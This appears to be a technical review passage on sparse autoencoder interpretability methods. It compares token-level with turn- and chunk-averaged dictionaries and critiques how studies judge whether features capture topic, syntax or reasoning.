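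The average also doesn't depend on the order of the vectors, a weakness it shares with any plain sum of features. Some information about order survives because attention has already added information about earlier words to each vector. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" would therefore have different averages, but the difference may be small in a long passage. Even a feature that survived averaging could only indicate that at some point in the turn a plural subject had appeared but its verb had not, which is true of most long turns.

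Der and colleagues tested their dictionary on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct in two ways. In the first, a judge model read descriptions of a turn's active features and tried to pick that turn from ten candidates. It chose correctly 95.0% of the time using ordinary token features, ranked by their highest activation in the turn, and 73.9% of the time using turn-averaged features. In the second, the judge read a summary of the turn and chose which of two lists of descriptions covered it more completely. It preferred turn-averaged features to the ordinary token features 79.7% of the time, and to all the alternatives 87.9% of the time on average. The second result depends on how the judge is prompted. One way of prompting it gave a win rate of 49.1%, no better than chance, while three others gave 62.7% to 83.1%.

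The summaries had 24 fields, including topic, tone, intent and how the text is organised. None covered grammatical relations between words, so better coverage doesn't show that the labels describe syntax better. But some of the gains went beyond topic. In an example Der and colleagues chose by hand, the answer was "The highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9 is 95", and one active turn-averaged feature was described as "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". The token features covered digits and numerical reasoning but not the mistake.

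The turn-averaged dictionary lost a great deal of detail about individual tokens. Its error in rebuilding single-token vectors was 1.80, compared with 0.16 for an ordinary SAE and 1 for outputting all zeros. A nested version, in which half the features also learn to rebuild the average, could rebuild both kinds of vector. Its error was 0.17 on single tokens and 0.12 on averages, close to the specialised dictionaries on both. The nested features did less well on coverage, winning at most 31.5% of their comparisons.

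### Three chunk-level dictionaries

Conversation turns vary in length, and averaging is only one way to use a longer span. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) separated the choice of a dictionary's input from the choice of its training target. They cut documents into neighbouring chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and ran each chunk through the model separately, so no information could pass between chunks. They trained three dictionaries on the chunks' average vectors and two on single tokens.

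| Dictionary | Input | What it has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | One token's vector | The same vector |
| Temporal | One token's vector | The same vector, with similar codes for neighbours |
| Mean-Chunk | Average of a chunk | The same average |
| Cross-Chunk | Average of a chunk | Average of the neighbouring chunk |
| Joint-Chunk | Average of a chunk | The same average, and the neighbour's from half the features |

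All five used layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, the same billion tokens of text, 65,536 features and an average of 128 active features per code. Cross-Chunk's training objective favours learning topics the most. Two neighbouring chunks of a document usually share a subject but few exact phrases, so the subject is more useful for predicting one from the other.

### What counts as a high-level feature

Wang and colleagues estimated how common high-level features are by drawing 1,000 features at random from each dictionary. A judge model read ten passages from different documents that strongly activated each feature, without being told which dictionary the feature came from. A feature counted as high-level if a single semantic or functional concept best explained at least six of the passages and no surface rule was enough to explain the pattern. In Mean-Chunk, 34.8% of features met this standard,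 compared with 17.2% in BatchTopK, a gap too large to be due to chance with samples of this size. The figure for the Temporal SAE was 16.8%, so encouraging neighbouring tokens to have similar codes did not help on this test.

The judge's instructions define surface rules to include exact words, fixed phrases, punctuation and "local syntax". A feature for plural nouns or for the start of a relative clause would therefore probably fail, even if it was consistent. If a dictionary lost 100 such features from its sample of 1,000 and gained 100 for medical or legal subjects, its score would rise by ten percentage points. The test can't distinguish this from a dictionary gaining features for meaning without losing any for grammar. The instructions do rule out "generic topical consistency", so a vague resemblance between passages should not have been enough to pass. Wang and colleagues don't report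 how many of the failing features were syntactic, but the judge recorded a concept for each feature, so a count from those records would help show whether features for grammar were lost.

A second comparison has a similar bias. Wang and colleagues scored written descriptions with a test much like detection, on whole passages of 128 tokens. Their instructions for writing the descriptions were to name a topic, domain, style, intent or discourse function and not to search for a trigger word. Under these rules, neither a feature that fires on "cabinet" nor one that fires between a plural subject and its verb could get its correct label. So higher scores for chunk-level features on this test are weak evidence that their labels are more accurate.

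### Retrieval with little shared wording

Wang and colleagues next tested whether the codes could match passages from the same document. For each query chunk, they ranked 749 candidates by how similar their codes were to the query's. The query and the correct chunk had at most a tenth of their combined distinct words in common. The correct chunk ranked in the top five 77.0% of the time for Cross-Chunk and 64.1% for the Temporal SAE, the better of the two token-level dictionaries.

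The low overlap rules out simple word matching, so these codes contain more than a list of words. But matching by topic is enough to succeed at the task, and no candidate tests whether the codes also record who did what. The task is also similar to what Cross-Chunk was trained to do, which was to predict another chunk of the same document. Cross-Chunk also did best on another test of topic, sorting scientific papers into eight fields, with 82.9% accuracy on papers from later years.

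### Backtracking without "wait"

Passages about reasoning provide stronger evidence that features encode something other than topic. Ma and colleagues had found that many supposed reasoning features respond to stock phrases. Wang and colleagues looked for features that detect five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking, in which someone revises an earlier choice after hitting an obstacle. They selected one feature per kind from each dictionary and set its threshold so that it fired on at most 5% of 208 unrelated documents. They then tested each feature on 100 new passages and on rewritten versions of those passages.

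One version of the passages kept the reasoning but removed words such as "wait". The Mean-Chunk feature detected backtracking in 66% of these passages, while each token-level feature detected it in less than 5%, about the false-positive rate allowed on unrelated text. The original passages covered many subjects, so a feature for a single topic could not have produced this result.

The design puts the token-level dictionaries at a disadvantage, though. In the rewriting, Wang and colleagues deliberately removed the words on which the BatchTopK and Temporal features had fired, to imitate a search for reasoning that lacks the usual cues. They did not remove whatever had activated the Mean-Chunk feature, which would be harder to identify. On the original passages, the Temporal SAE had the highest average detection rate across the five kinds of reasoning.

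Some of the difference between dictionaries can also come from how researchers combine activations rather than from what the features encode. Wang and colleagues initially counted a token-level feature as active if it passed its threshold on any token in the document. When they instead averaged its activations within 128-token chunks and reset the threshold, BatchTopK's detection of backtracking in the original passages fell by 31 percentage points, while its rate of correctly rejecting passages that had the cue words but no backtracking rose by 24 points. The Temporal SAE's results changed by no more than five points.

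Despite the 66% result, the Mean-Chunk feature might respond to setbacks in general rather than represent the relation between obstacle and revision. The passages without backtracking don't test this, because they kept the topic and setting but replaced the events. A harder negative example would keep the words and topic nearly the same but change the order of events, so that the travellers choose the alternative route before they learn that the road is blocked.

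The Joint-Chunk results give some further evidence of a trade-off. When Wang and colleagues gave more weight to predicting the neighbouring chunk, the dictionary rebuilt its own chunk less well and detected less of the reasoning in the original passages. Its retrieval and classification scores changed less.

### Longer context without averaging

A dictionary can use a longer context without averaging over it. Lubana and colleagues split each token's vector into a part that an attention layer can predict from earlier tokens and a "novel" remainder, which they encode with an ordinary SAE. Each token has its own code for each part. In stories, the codes for the predictable part grouped tokens by event, while ordinary SAE codes grouped them mainly by word.

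They also tried sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb although "the old man" looks like a noun phrase. Clustering the words by their SAE codes produced groups that matched the misleading reading, while clustering them by the predictable codes produced groups that matched the correct one. This suggests that longer context can preserve syntax if each position keeps its own code.

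A larger test compared 50 such sentences with unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". The similarities between the predictable codes for subject, verb and object were nearly the same in both sets, while the similarities between SAE codes differed a lot. This is weaker evidence than the clusters, because a code that blends in all the earlier words would change little from word to word however the sentence is read.

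The method also doesn't yet provide labels for this structure. The predictable code has no limit on how many features can be active, and Lubana and colleagues wrote feature descriptions only for the novel part, which behaves much like an ordinary SAE. The split worked best around the middle of the network. About 81% of the way through a Llama model, the predictable part no longer dominated the code.

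*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) instead uses an encoder that reads one step of a chain of reasoning together with the steps before it, and a decoder that must write the step out again token by token. Information about word order helps with this task, but would not help a decoder that only has to rebuild an average. Some of that information could come from the earlier steps or from the decoder's own knowledge of grammar, so the features would still need testing.

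### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Wang and colleagues matched the model, layer, text, dictionary size and number of active features per code. But a 128-token chunk gets one chunk-level code with about 128 active features, while a token-level SAE gives it 128 codes with about 16,000 activations in total. The token-level SAE was also trained on a billion token vectors, and the chunk-level dictionary on about five million averages. A fairer study would train dictionaries on spans of 1, 8, 32 and 128 tokens, matching first the number of examples and then the number of activations per passage. If both comparisons gave the same result, span length would be the likely cause of any difference between the dictionaries. The number of parameters each method adds also matters. Luo and colleagues calculate that the attention layer in Lubana and colleagues' method adds about a billion, while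 their own method adds about 16,000.

The scoring should give every feature the same number of chances to fire on a passage, with thresholds set on the same background text. The model that writes the labels should get the same instructions for every dictionary, and those instructions should allow a label to name a word, a topic or a relation. Der and colleagues had to use different instructions for their two kinds of feature, because one kind has a value for each token and the other has a single value for the whole turn. Showing both as whole-passage values would remove that difference but hide the tokens that identify a word feature. Labeling each dictionary's features under both displays would be better.

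Researchers should also report results for topic, word sense, syntax and relations separately, instead of grouping syntax with punctuation as "surface". To test relations, they could compare a passage containing "The dog bit the man" with the same passage containing "The man bit the dog", and repeat this with many nouns and verbs. To test topic, they could keep the sentence structure and change the content words, as Ravfogel and colleagues did. If training on longer spans improves topic at the expense of structure, the resulting dictionaries should do better on the topic pairs and worse on the relation pairs.
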